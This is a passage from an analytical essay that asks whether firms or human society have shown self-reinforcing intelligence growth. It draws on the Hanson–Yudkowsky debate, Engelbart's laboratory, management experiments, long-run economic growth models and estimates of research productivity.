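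The three routes could cause an explosion on their own only if large gains kept coming at shorter and shorter intervals. Sharing and filtering can improve within a few years, but both seem to run out after a few doublings at most. Making members abler could yield far more, at least if repeated embryo selection ever works, but each round takes about thirty years. Combining the routes would therefore probably give an organisation a burst of progress followed by a long wait. The most direct way to change this would be a treatment that made adults much better at research within months and that its users could then improve, but no drug tested so far comes close.

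## Whether an organisation's improvements feed back and can be copied

A burst of progress becomes an explosion only if its gains help produce further gains. The issue tracker in the 2012 discussion did this on a small scale, because its developers used it in their work on the tracker itself. At least one laboratory tried to organise all its work around such a loop, and economists have studied what happens to improvements in ordinary firms.

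### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. For example, precise lathes help engineers make better measuring instruments, which help them make more precise lathes. When such a loop has only a few types of tool and each greatly helps people improve the next, the tools may improve together very quickly.

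UberTool believes it has found an unusually good set of such tools. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs were low enough, it would enter most of the world's industries at once and dominate them. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

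He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart, then at the Stanford Research Institute, published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a plan for using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. In a definition quoted by Nielsen (2015), Engelbart described this as "a way of life in an integrated domain" rather than a set of "isolated clever tricks". People's hunches and trial and error would work together with better concepts, better notation and electronic aids. The system's builders would be its first users, so each version would help them build the next.

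Engelbart later divided an organisation's activities into its ordinary work, its efforts to improve that work, and its efforts to get better at improving. In a hospital, doctors treat patients, a project team shortens the waiting lists, and somebody else works out how project teams could find and test ideas faster. He thought organisations neglected the third kind of activity, and that even competitors could safely cooperate on it.

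The scheme could produce an explosion in principle. A firm that becomes 2 per cent more productive each year doubles its productivity in 35 years. If work on the improvement process raises that rate by a tenth of its value every year, the firm is improving at about 5 per cent a year after a decade, which would double its productivity in about 14 years. The doubling time keeps shrinking as long as the firm can keep raising the rate by a tenth each year. That condition is as demanding as the one the scheme was meant to satisfy, since methods of improvement may also get harder to improve.

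Engelbart's team worked on the plan for years and built much of what he had foreseen. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, including the first computer mouse shown in public, along with hypertext, video conferencing and text that several people could edit remotely. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. He had never claimed, though, that the team might get ahead of the rest of the world.

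Hanson thought Engelbart's team lacked the many small insights that a large community supplies, so he doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern tools.

Yudkowsky's explanation, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", is that the tools did not help with the most important part of the work. Engelbart was rightly enthusiastic about cutting and pasting text, which is much easier than retyping a page. But suppose he overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's work is struggling with the typewriter. Then a tool he expected to make writers 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more productive, because most of the work is thinking of good arguments and good sentences. For the same reason, the tool would do little to speed up the invention of the next one.

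Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had imagined users like himself. Most people aren't like Engelbart, and no software has yet given an average user his abilities. Yudkowsky's example of what ordinary organisations do with good tools is the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in it, and after arguing for over a year they produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

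Hanson found the low estimate hard to believe. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gain is the part that people can reinvest in making still better tools. He pointed out that some excellent programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor that people can use without a mouse, and doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

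The two explanations are compatible, and one failed laboratory isn't enough evidence to distinguish between them. The loss of funding also makes the case harder to interpret, since nobody knows what the team would have done with another twenty years. Still, the team used its own tools for a long time while it had money, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky saw any sign that it was getting faster and faster at making new ones.

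Engelbart's loop arguably did take off, but outside his laboratory. Engineers now design computer chips on computers that run on the previous generation of chips, and could hardly design them without computers. Yudkowsky largely agrees, and says that computer mice did take over the world. But he describes this as a broad, slow cascade that merged into ordinary economic growth. Engelbart's own organisation was a small part of it.

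### The arithmetic of feedback

The cascade factor k shows how much difference a weak loop makes. One improvement sets off k others, which set off k² more, and so on. When k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.1, the original improvement and everything that follows from it add up to 1.1 improvements. The total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1 it grows without limit. An organisation's feedback loop could therefore multiply the gains from each new idea by ten, and the improvements that follow each idea would still eventually stop.

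The change at k = 1 is abrupt even if k rises smoothly. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) again uses the example of the Chicago reactor of 1942, which physicists built up in layers of graphite and uranium. Enrico Fermi, who led the work, calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. At a k of 0.9994, one neutron leads to about 1,700 in total before the reaction dies away, while at 1.0006 the reaction grows until somebody stops it. So the fact that organisations have not had an intelligence explosion does not by itself show that their k is low, as it could be 0.2 or 0.95.

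Nobody can measure k in an organisation as Fermi measured it in his reactor, because neutrons are all alike and a firm can't make the same improvement twice. Yudkowsky makes this point about discoveries. Calculus made a huge range of problems easier, but nobody could repeat what Newton did and get a second calculus twice as powerful. For an organisation, k can only be an average over very different improvements, and it may fall as the firm uses up the easy ones.

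A firm also gets most of its progress from other people. Yudkowsky supposes that a company creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and then makes its own research 50 per cent more productive. For every 99 units of progress it gets from outside, it now makes 1.5 units instead of 1, so its total rises by 0.5 per cent. As he notes, companies and universities routinely lose more than 10 per cent of their scientists' potential to obstacles they create themselves, so nobody would notice such a small gain.

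The number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, k, is proportional to the share of what a firm uses that it makes itself. If k would be 2 in a firm that made everything for itself, it is only 0.02 in a firm that makes 1 per cent of what it uses. To reach a k of 1, that firm would need improvements that would each set off 100 others if it made everything itself. A firm that made a fifth of what it uses would need improvements that would each set off five.

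Yudkowsky gives another example in which a firm's 50 per cent productivity gain leads to further gains of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, making it about 67 per cent more productive overall. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains working on the same technology, the firm still could not come close to replacing them.

One remedy is for the firm to make more of what it uses. Engelbart bought his computers and electricity from other companies, so his team couldn't use its better methods to improve either of them. Yudkowsky thought that runaway improvement becomes more plausible as an organisation does more in-house. But he did not think Engelbart would have succeeded even with his own chip factory and power station, because using computers to make computers did not seem powerful enough to keep k above 1.

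Self-sufficiency is also very expensive. If a firm made 1 per cent of the progress it used and wanted to make half, it would have to do about 50 times as much research as it does now, in fields where others are already better. Until it caught up, it would be using worse chips and software than its rivals. Specialisation makes organisations productive, but it also keeps their feedback loops open, because they rely on progress made elsewhere.

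### Improvements in real firms

The best evidence on how much a firm can gain from better management comes from an experiment near Mumbai. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes how researchers randomly chose 11 of 17 large textile firms to receive free help from an international consultancy. The 17 firms had 28 plants between them and an average of about 270 employees each. Their factory floors were often dirty, many firms kept their yarn in no particular order, and defects were so common that 19 per cent of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth.

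The consultants spent about a month assessing every plant, including those in the comparison group. They then worked with each plant in the 11 chosen firms for four more months, about 15 days a month, to introduce practices from a list of 38. Most were simple, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording each defect by type and reviewing the records every day. Defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4 per cent, and productivity rose by 16.6 per cent within a year. The researchers put the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year.

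These are large gains from a few months' work, and because chance decided which firms received help, they probably don't just reflect better firms managing themselves better. They support the claim that many organisations perform far below their potential. But the practices were already standard in America, Europe and Japan. India's productivity was about 40 per cent of America's, so a firm at the Indian average would need six successive gains of this size to reach the American average. After that, it would have no more practices to import and would have to invent new ones.

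The firms reinvested some of their gains. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports that those with consultants opened more plants within three years. But a firm with more plants is not necessarily better at improving. Some of the new practices look more promising, because a plant that records its defects every day can find the causes of problems that the consultants never saw. If this feedback were strong, the plants should have kept adding good practices after the consultants left.

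*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the original plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted. They were still much better managed than the comparison plants, so the help had a lasting effect. The reasons given most often for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors were short of time.

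If the losses were steady, halving in nine years means losing about 7 per cent a year. A plant with 30 good practices would then have to restore or replace about two a year to keep 30. The follow-up counted practices rather than measuring k, but it makes a high k hard to believe for firms like these. It is less clear whether this finding applies much to a chip maker or a research institute, which employ people to work on improvement full time.

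Analog Devices, an American chip maker, had such people, and its improvements came quickly. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1997) describes a programme the company began in the late 1980s, in which teams of employees found and removed the causes of defects. The share of working chips doubled, production time halved, and the number of defective products reaching customers fell by a factor of ten, but the company's financial results got worse.

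Part of the trouble was that some activities improve faster than others. A team can change a step in manufacturing and see the result within weeks, but a new product takes years to develop and sell. Suppose a factory doubles its output of working chips with the same staff while demand grows by 20 per cent. It now needs only 60 per cent of its capacity. Managers come under pressure to lay people off, and the remaining employees learn that a good suggestion may lead to a colleague being laid off. Sterman and colleagues built a simulation of the company in which these side effects undermined people's commitment to the programme. A successful improvement can therefore reduce the number of improvements that follow.

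Cutting defects also had a more basic limit. Arthur Schneiderman, who ran the company's quality programme, found that teams tended to halve their defects at regular intervals. Defects therefore fell exponentially, but each halving added fewer good products than the last. If 10 per cent of a factory's products are faulty, the first halving adds 5 good products per 100, the second adds 2.5 and the third 1.25. All the halvings together can add only 10, twice the first gain, as in a cascade with k = 0.5. The company would have to improve something other than its defect rate to keep growing.

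*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why many programmes stall much earlier. A manager who is behind schedule can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Working harder raises output at once, while improvement takes months and uses hours that could have gone into production, so managers put it off.

A team might spend 32 hours a week on production and 8 on maintenance and improvement. If it moves all 40 hours to production, output rises by 25 per cent immediately. But without maintenance, its equipment and methods become 2 per cent less productive each month, and after 11 months output is back where it started. Returning the 8 hours to maintenance and improvement would then cut output by a fifth, so the manager thinks the team can't spare the time. This loop is also self-reinforcing, but it makes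 the organisation worse. The overworked directors in India may have been caught in something similar.

A firm would probably keep improving for longer if it promised that no one would lose a job because of an improvement, and if it protected the hours it sets aside for improvement work. An intelligence explosion would still require each improvement to lead to at least one more of equal value, and none of these studies found anything close to that.

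### Copying improvements within a firm

An improvement is worth more if the whole organisation can use it. A method that saves each branch £10,000 a year saves a chain of 500 branches £5 million a year, and some of that money could pay for research into the next method. In the Indian firms, many of the new practices spread between plants with the same owner.

Copying a successful practice is often hard, even within one company. Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) examined 122 attempts, in eight companies, to transfer a practice from one part of the company to another. The recipients often lacked the background knowledge to use the practice, the two units found it hard to work together, and frequently nobody knew exactly why the practice worked. Szulanski found that these obstacles mattered more than motivation, although managers tended to blame failures on motivational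 problems such as a unit's reluctance to adopt something it had not invented.

When people don't know which details matter, they are likely to leave some out. If a practice has 20 essential details and a new site has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, only about 36 per cent of sites will get them all right. If the chance for each detail is 99 per cent, about 82 per cent of sites will.

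Intel, the chip maker, adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly" so that it did not have to guess which details mattered. Each new factory reproduced the equipment, settings and procedures of the one where engineers had developed the process, including details that nobody could show to be important. This made copying much more reliable. But because the sites had to stay the same, an engineer who thought of an improvement could not just try it at one site. The sites could adopt a change together once engineers had proved it, so each change took longer to test and approve. An organisation that copies this way gives up some of the variety from which new improvements come.

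### Why firms do not evolve

Natural selection made very complicated improvements without anybody understanding them. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) explains why competition is not enough to improve firms in the same way, even if good firms survive and set up new ones while bad firms go bankrupt.

The argument uses an equation by the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form,

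change in the average characteristic = covariance of the characteristic with relative fitness

Fitness here means the number of offspring, and covariance measures how strongly two things vary together. If firms with good accounts leave more offspring than firms with bad ones, the next generation will have better accounts on average, but only if the offspring inherit this trait. Much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be in both firms at once, so a spin-off may resemble its parent only loosely.

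Suppose that in each generation the firms that produce offspring are 10 points better than their generation's average, and that a new firm inherits half of its parent's advantage over an unchanging industry norm. The first generation of offspring is 5 points better than the norm, the second is 7.5 points better, and later ones approach a limit of 10. If firms inherited nine-tenths of the advantage, the limit would be 90. Only perfect inheritance would let the gains build up indefinitely. The gains add up as they do in a cascade, with the inherited share in place of k.

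DNA is copied almost perfectly, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Even so, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that corporations have had at most ten generations. Bankruptcy removes some incompetent firms, but he compares this to short-lived stars burning out, which doesn't make new stars last longer. People designed almost everything complicated in a firm.

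One reader pointed out that firms don't need offspring, because they can copy a successful idea from a rival. In principle, this could work much faster than inheritance. Another reader answered that American manufacturers had been very slow to adopt statistical quality control, a set of methods for finding the causes of defects, even though its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. In the Indian experiment, too, few of the practices spread between the firms in the study in nine years, although they were profitable and easy to describe.

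According to J-PAL, the firms had often never heard of the less common practices, and did not believe that the common ones would raise their profits. The 2011 version of *Does Management Matter?* calls modern management a technology that spreads slowly between firms, and says that limits on entry and growth protected badly managed firms from competition.

### Mortality and size

If firms accumulated improvements, we would expect old firms to disappear less often than young ones. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Mortality of Companies*, using records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies. They found that a company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. In every sector, about half of any group of companies disappeared within roughly ten years. At that rate, about 3 per cent would last fifty years.

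This is much shorter than the average life of 40 to 50 years that a commenter in the 2012 discussion quoted from a magazine article. In the ten-year figure, a company dies when it stops reporting sales, often because another company has bought it. The purchase may destroy what the company had learned or spread it through a larger organisation. Rivals also improve, so a firm could get steadily better at everything and still be in as much danger as before. The finding is evidence against the idea that firms build up a private advantage that protects them, but it doesn't show whether they improve.

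A similar difficulty affects the earlier finding by Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt, two of Daepp's co-authors, that profit per employee falls as companies grow. West blamed bureaucracy. If he is right, that would weaken the loop, because a firm that reinvested its profits in more staff would get less from each of them. If profits grow by 87 per cent whenever the number of employees doubles, profit per head falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling, and a firm 1,000 times as large earns about half as much per head.

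But profit is a poor measure of capability. Competition may force a large firm to pass its gains on to customers as lower prices, so its profits stay flat while its methods improve. A firm may also grow by moving into businesses such as retailing, which need many employees and earn little from each. And the total still rises in this example, by a factor of about 500. To learn whether size weakens the loop, one would need to know how many useful improvements large and small firms make per employee, and how many of those lead to further improvements.

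### Leaks to rivals

UberTool's plan depended on secrecy, but secrets leak when employees change jobs, customers take products apart, and suppliers sell the same machine to everyone. Hanson adds that leaks are more useful to rivals who use the same standards, because they can fit what they learn straight into their own designs. Firms that buy from each other also share their gains without leaks, since a successful firm orders more from its suppliers.

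Copying limits how far a firm can get ahead of its rivals. Suppose that one firm makes improvements worth 3 per cent a year more than its rivals do, and that they copy each improvement five years later. The firm's lead grows for five years, to about 16 per cent, and then stops growing, because its rivals lack only its last five years of improvements. If they copy within a year, the lead is 3 per cent. To keep extending its lead, the firm would have to improve at an increasing rate or keep its secrets for longer.

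The same leaks make everyone else more productive. Suppose an industry has 100 equal firms, each making 1 per cent of the progress that they all use, and one discovers how to make research 50 per cent more productive. If it keeps the method to itself, the progress available to it rises by 0.5 per cent, as in Yudkowsky's example. If it shares the method with the other 99, progress rises by 50 per cent for all 100. UberTool would have had a much stronger feedback loop if it had given its tools away, but it would have had no lead. A firm may well still prefer secrecy, because its profits depend on being better than its rivals, not on how fast the industry moves.

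Sharing can even make growth accelerate, at least on paper. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a case in which the research workforce grows through its own research, and each researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number because they learn a little from one another. If A is the number of researchers,

rate of change of A = c × A × log A, with c a constant

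The growth rate is then proportional to log A, so it is twice as high with a million researchers as with a thousand. The paper warns that this is a narrow case, and that duplicated work or a shortage of new ideas could easily cancel the effect. The equation also applies only if research produces more researchers. AI developers can add researchers by running more copies of a program, but an industry has to recruit and train people. Its discoveries increase the number of researchers only slowly, by making society rich enough to support more.

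## What the growth of human society shows about returns to research

Modern discoveries increase the number of researchers only slowly. For most of history the effect was more direct, because a better plough fed more people, and some of them had new ideas. Society as a whole also makes nearly everything it uses, so it is much closer to a closed loop than any firm is. Some writers think society has already had an intelligence explosion.

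### Whether society has already exploded

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that there have already been several intelligence explosions, and that each happened because people or their ancestors found a new way of thinking together, not because their brains improved. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people inherit knowledge instead of rediscovering it, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlasted their staff. One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, in a system they describe as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

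The scribe is a good example of how an organisation can do more than its members understand. But Evans and colleagues don't show that grain accounting helped anyone invent better accounting, let alone that each improvement came sooner than the last.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi says the explosion has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he argues that the Singularity, a technological upheaval too great to see beyond, was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He finds the usual signs in that period, including exponential but unpredictable technological growth, the conquest of distance, and vast information-processing systems indifferent to the people inside them, which he identifies as markets and bureaucracies.

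Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank" notion and concedes that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent the way people are. The signs he gives show how large and disorienting the change was. An economy could have all of them even if its doubling time stayed the same.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes two senses of "intelligence". An individual's cognitive capacity has hardly changed over historical time, but what the paper calls techne, the ability to solve problems with whatever tools and methods are available, has grown enormously. On this account, any growth in society's intelligence was growth in its techne. This is still relevant to organisations, because their tools count as part of them.

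Yudkowsky replies to claims that the explosion has already happened by arguing that we should keep the word for growth that is very fast relative to the observer. The step from stone tools to satellites was sudden on a geological scale, but a weaver in 1800 would have seen the world economy double perhaps once in a lifetime. Still, society's doubling time could have been shrinking for thousands of years, too slowly for anyone alive to notice, and that would be an explosion in the strict sense. The question is whether it did shrink, and whether society's own improvements caused it to.

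### People and ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that population growth and technological progress reinforce each other. In his model, more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike most resources, so a population twice as large makes technology improve twice as fast for everybody.

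In the simplest version, population P is proportional to the level of technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population. So

growth rate of P = c × P, with c a constant

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If 100 million people take 1,000 years to become 200 million, the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250. All the doublings after the first take 1,000 years in total, at which point the formula gives an infinite population. This is hyperbolic growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.

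Hanson thinks that history moved in steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted the sum of four exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
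| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The unnamed mode may be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson preferred a three-mode version that allowed for a gradual change. The four-curve model had an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004.

These changes of mode are the rare bursts that Hanson later cited against Yudkowsky. He argues that most fast-growing sectors slow down as they become large relative to the whole economy, but the few behind these changes raised the whole economy's growth rate to their own. He tentatively suggests that science started the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

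Growth within each of Hanson's modes is only exponential, and it accelerates when one mode replaces another. He calculated that if another change were as large as the earlier ones, the economy might double every couple of weeks. That forecast is based on two or three past transitions, which is very little to extrapolate from.

David Roodman went back to a smooth curve in an analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when it was about $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. He added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and let their effects carry forward. In the fitted model, output most likely becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman takes this as a warning about the model, though he doesn't think we should dismiss the pattern behind it.

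The model does not fit all the data well. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, about 95 per cent of the simulated histories had lower output in 1820 than actually occurred. Output was also unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, so the industrial revolution looks like more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth trend. Growth since 1990, on the other hand, has been unexpectedly slow.

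We can convert his result into the returns parameter r, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Roodman's equation, leaving out the shocks, is

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B, with s a constant

Growth is exponential if B is 0 and accelerates if B is greater than 0. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman puts B at about 0.55, whereas Kremer had found a value of 1. In Forethought's model, capability grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). If we treat output as capability and assume that society puts a constant share of it into finding new ideas, then

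1 − 1/r = 0.55, so r ≈ 2.2

Each doubling then takes about 68 per cent as long as the last. If the data are right, human society met the strict test for an explosion when averaged over twelve thousand years, though some of the early doublings took very long.

### Doubts about the early data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but finds very little evidence that this continued an older trend. Most of the earlier figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

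An error in one population estimate can make growth appear to speed up when it actually slowed down. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,140 years in the second, so growth sped up. But if there were 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed down.

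Garfinkel also thinks that Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in early growth. This would weaken the loop even if the population figures were right, because a village that clears more forest can feed more people without learning anything new. He thinks the evidence fits a single transition around the industrial revolution at least as well as a long acceleration.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in the comments that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show anything, but thought this left the case for continuous acceleration largely intact. Growth has accelerated since 1500, the one period with decent data. Three separate exponential curves also have more adjustable parameters than one smooth process, so they will usually fit better whether or not they are true. Another commenter found the stepwise account more natural, because most industries seem to grow in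 spurts and then level off.

Roodman conceded that acceleration may come in episodes, and that those episodes may all be behind us. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the past as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the feedback loop between people and ideas. That seems about right, because the increase in growth around the industrial revolution is well established, but the evidence that this feedback had been building towards it since farming began is weak.

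### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Even if the loop once worked as Kremer described, it no longer does. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In most of the world, people have become richer and had fewer children, so extra output now mostly raises living standards.

Economic growth has slowed too. A comment quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, a post about the long-run trend, points out that the world economy grew by around 6 per cent a year in 1965 but only about 3.5 per cent a year after it had doubled in size three more times. Roodman's equation predicts that the growth rate should have roughly tripled over those doublings. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the earlier trend.

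This slowdown could be due to slower growth in the number of people looking for ideas, even if ideas aren't running out. But the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, because countries have moved a larger share of their people into research. That can't continue indefinitely. If one worker in a hundred does research, and the number of researchers grows by 4.3 per cent a year while the workforce grows by 1 per cent, every worker would be a researcher after about 140 years.

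### What researchers get for their effort

To find out whether returns to research have fallen, we need to compare results with the effort that went into them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for the American economy and for several industries. They divided spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives an effective number of researchers, and then calculated

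research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

For the whole economy, growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has risen by a factor of 23, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, America has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

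Research productivity has fallen in most of the areas studied. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But by the same measure, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and cotton research also became more productive on one measure.

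The factor of 41 is less alarming than it sounds, because Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by percentage growth. By that measure, a fixed research staff that added the same amount to productivity every year would count as getting worse. The increase in researchers accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth for a factor of less than 2. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That question is useful here because an explosion would require growth faster than exponential, and a system that struggles to sustain exponential growth is a long way from that.

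Their equation for the decline is

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is productivity, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Forethought's A = E^r gives the same equation if the number of researchers is the rate at which cumulative research E increases. Then

r = 1/β

The table uses the estimates by Bloom and colleagues and those in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), where they tried other ways of adjusting for researchers' wages.

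| What improves | β | r | Gain when cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, main estimate | 3.4 | 0.29 | 23 per cent |
| US productivity, other wage adjustments | 2.5 to 2.6 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 31 to 32 per cent |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 10 to 17 per cent |
| Productivity in chip manufacturing | 0.3 | 3.3 | tenfold |
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 32-fold |

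The conversion assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, that returns stay the same over time, and that the research counted in the figures produced all the growth. The last assumption is false for America, which also uses ideas from abroad and grows partly for reasons unrelated to research. So the estimates are rough, but r for the whole economy would have to be more than twice the estimate to reach the threshold of 1.

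Even an r above 1 produces acceleration only if doubling productivity also doubles research effort. Research effort grows less than that in the American economy, because wages tend to double when productivity does, and the same share of national income then hires the same number of researchers. Researchers do get better instruments, but the estimates already include that benefit, because Bloom and colleagues count researchers without adjusting for their tools. With r between 0.29 and 0.40, each doubling of productivity would take roughly three to five times as long as the last, even if research effort did double with productivity.

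Chips, by contrast, have an r of 5, far above the threshold, yet the chip industry has not exploded. An r of 5 would produce an explosion only if doubling the density of chips also doubled the research effort behind them. Each doubling of density took about 15 per cent more research than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Engineers used better computers to design each generation, but this didn't make up the difference, so companies kept hiring. Demand for better chips justified the expense, and the rest of the economy supplied the people.

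The American figures are lower than the r of 2.2 from Roodman's fit partly because the two measure different things. In a farming society, better technology increased both output per person and the number of people. In a standard model where land accounts for a third of farm income, each doubling of technology eventually supports eight times as many people. Output then doubles three times for every doubling of technology, so r for output is three times r for technology. With the modern estimates, that gives an r for output between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that spans the threshold.

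Nobody knows whether modern returns to research apply to ancient farmers. But the calculation agrees with Garfinkel's finding that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. It also shows that the loop depended heavily on population, since the same returns fall well short of the threshold without the additional people.

### The burden of knowledge

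One reason for falling returns may be that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, which is often called the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite 2009 work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams were growing. He argued that each generation has to master more earlier discoveries before it can add its own.

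Longer training leaves less time for research. Someone who starts research at 25 and retires at 65 has forty working years, and starting at 30 removes an eighth of them. Researchers can limit the delay by specialising, but then a problem that one person could once have solved needs several, who have to explain their parts to one another. This links Jones's two trends and suggests why an organisation cannot escape the burden just by hiring more specialists.

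If this is the main reason for falling returns, it supports the human-limits view, and in particular Yudkowsky's point that each newborn has to start from scratch. If returns fell because earlier researchers found the easiest ideas first, that supports the general-limits view instead. The fall in research productivity would look the same in either case.

### Whether ideas are really harder to find

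Falling returns to research may not mean that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed patenting in all American firms over 45 years. They separated the step from research to patents from the step from patents to growth. Patents per unit of research input rose on average. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. The part of growth not explained by patents fell.

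If they are right, the American estimate of r may be too low. Suppose that an economy grew by 2 per cent a year in 1980, with research contributing 0.5 percentage points and other factors 1.5. If it still grows by 2 per cent today but research contributes 1.5 points, the contribution of research has tripled while total growth has not changed. A calculation that attributes all growth to research would miss this increase.

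Patents are a questionable measure of ideas, however. Firms can file more of them because the law or their strategy has changed, and the average patent may represent a smaller idea than it once did. An earlier version of the paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), addresses part of this objection by reporting little sign of a general decline in high-quality patenting. But a patent that ranks highly among others of its time may be worth less than a leading patent from 1980.

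The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to speed up growth by adding researchers. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs more and better researchers, human or machine. If the obstacle is outside research, extra researchers will add less to growth than the number of their discoveries suggests.

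*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* is more optimistic. It argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that over most of history the improvement has outweighed the added difficulty. On this view, the recent slowdown is the exception. But part of the improvement came from growth in the number of people looking, and that growth has slowed.

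### One organisation and human research as a whole

A single organisation can still turn its gains into more researchers, which society has largely stopped doing. A successful company can double its research staff in a few years by hiring people others have raised and educated. Accordingly, the firm-level figures from Bloom and colleagues look better than those for the economy. Measuring progress among listed companies by sales, employment, market value or sales per worker gives a β between 0.9 and 1.8, which puts r between about 0.6 and 1.1.

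Those values are close to 1, but they are probably too high. The calculation leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, and a firm can sell more without inventing anything. A company that doubles its sales can also double its research only if it can find enough people to hire. If a laboratory of 1,000 researchers doubled every five years, it would need about a million after fifty years and more than a billion after a hundred. Long before then, its growth would have to slow to the rate at which society produces researchers, much as nearly all of Hanson's fast-growing sectors slowed.

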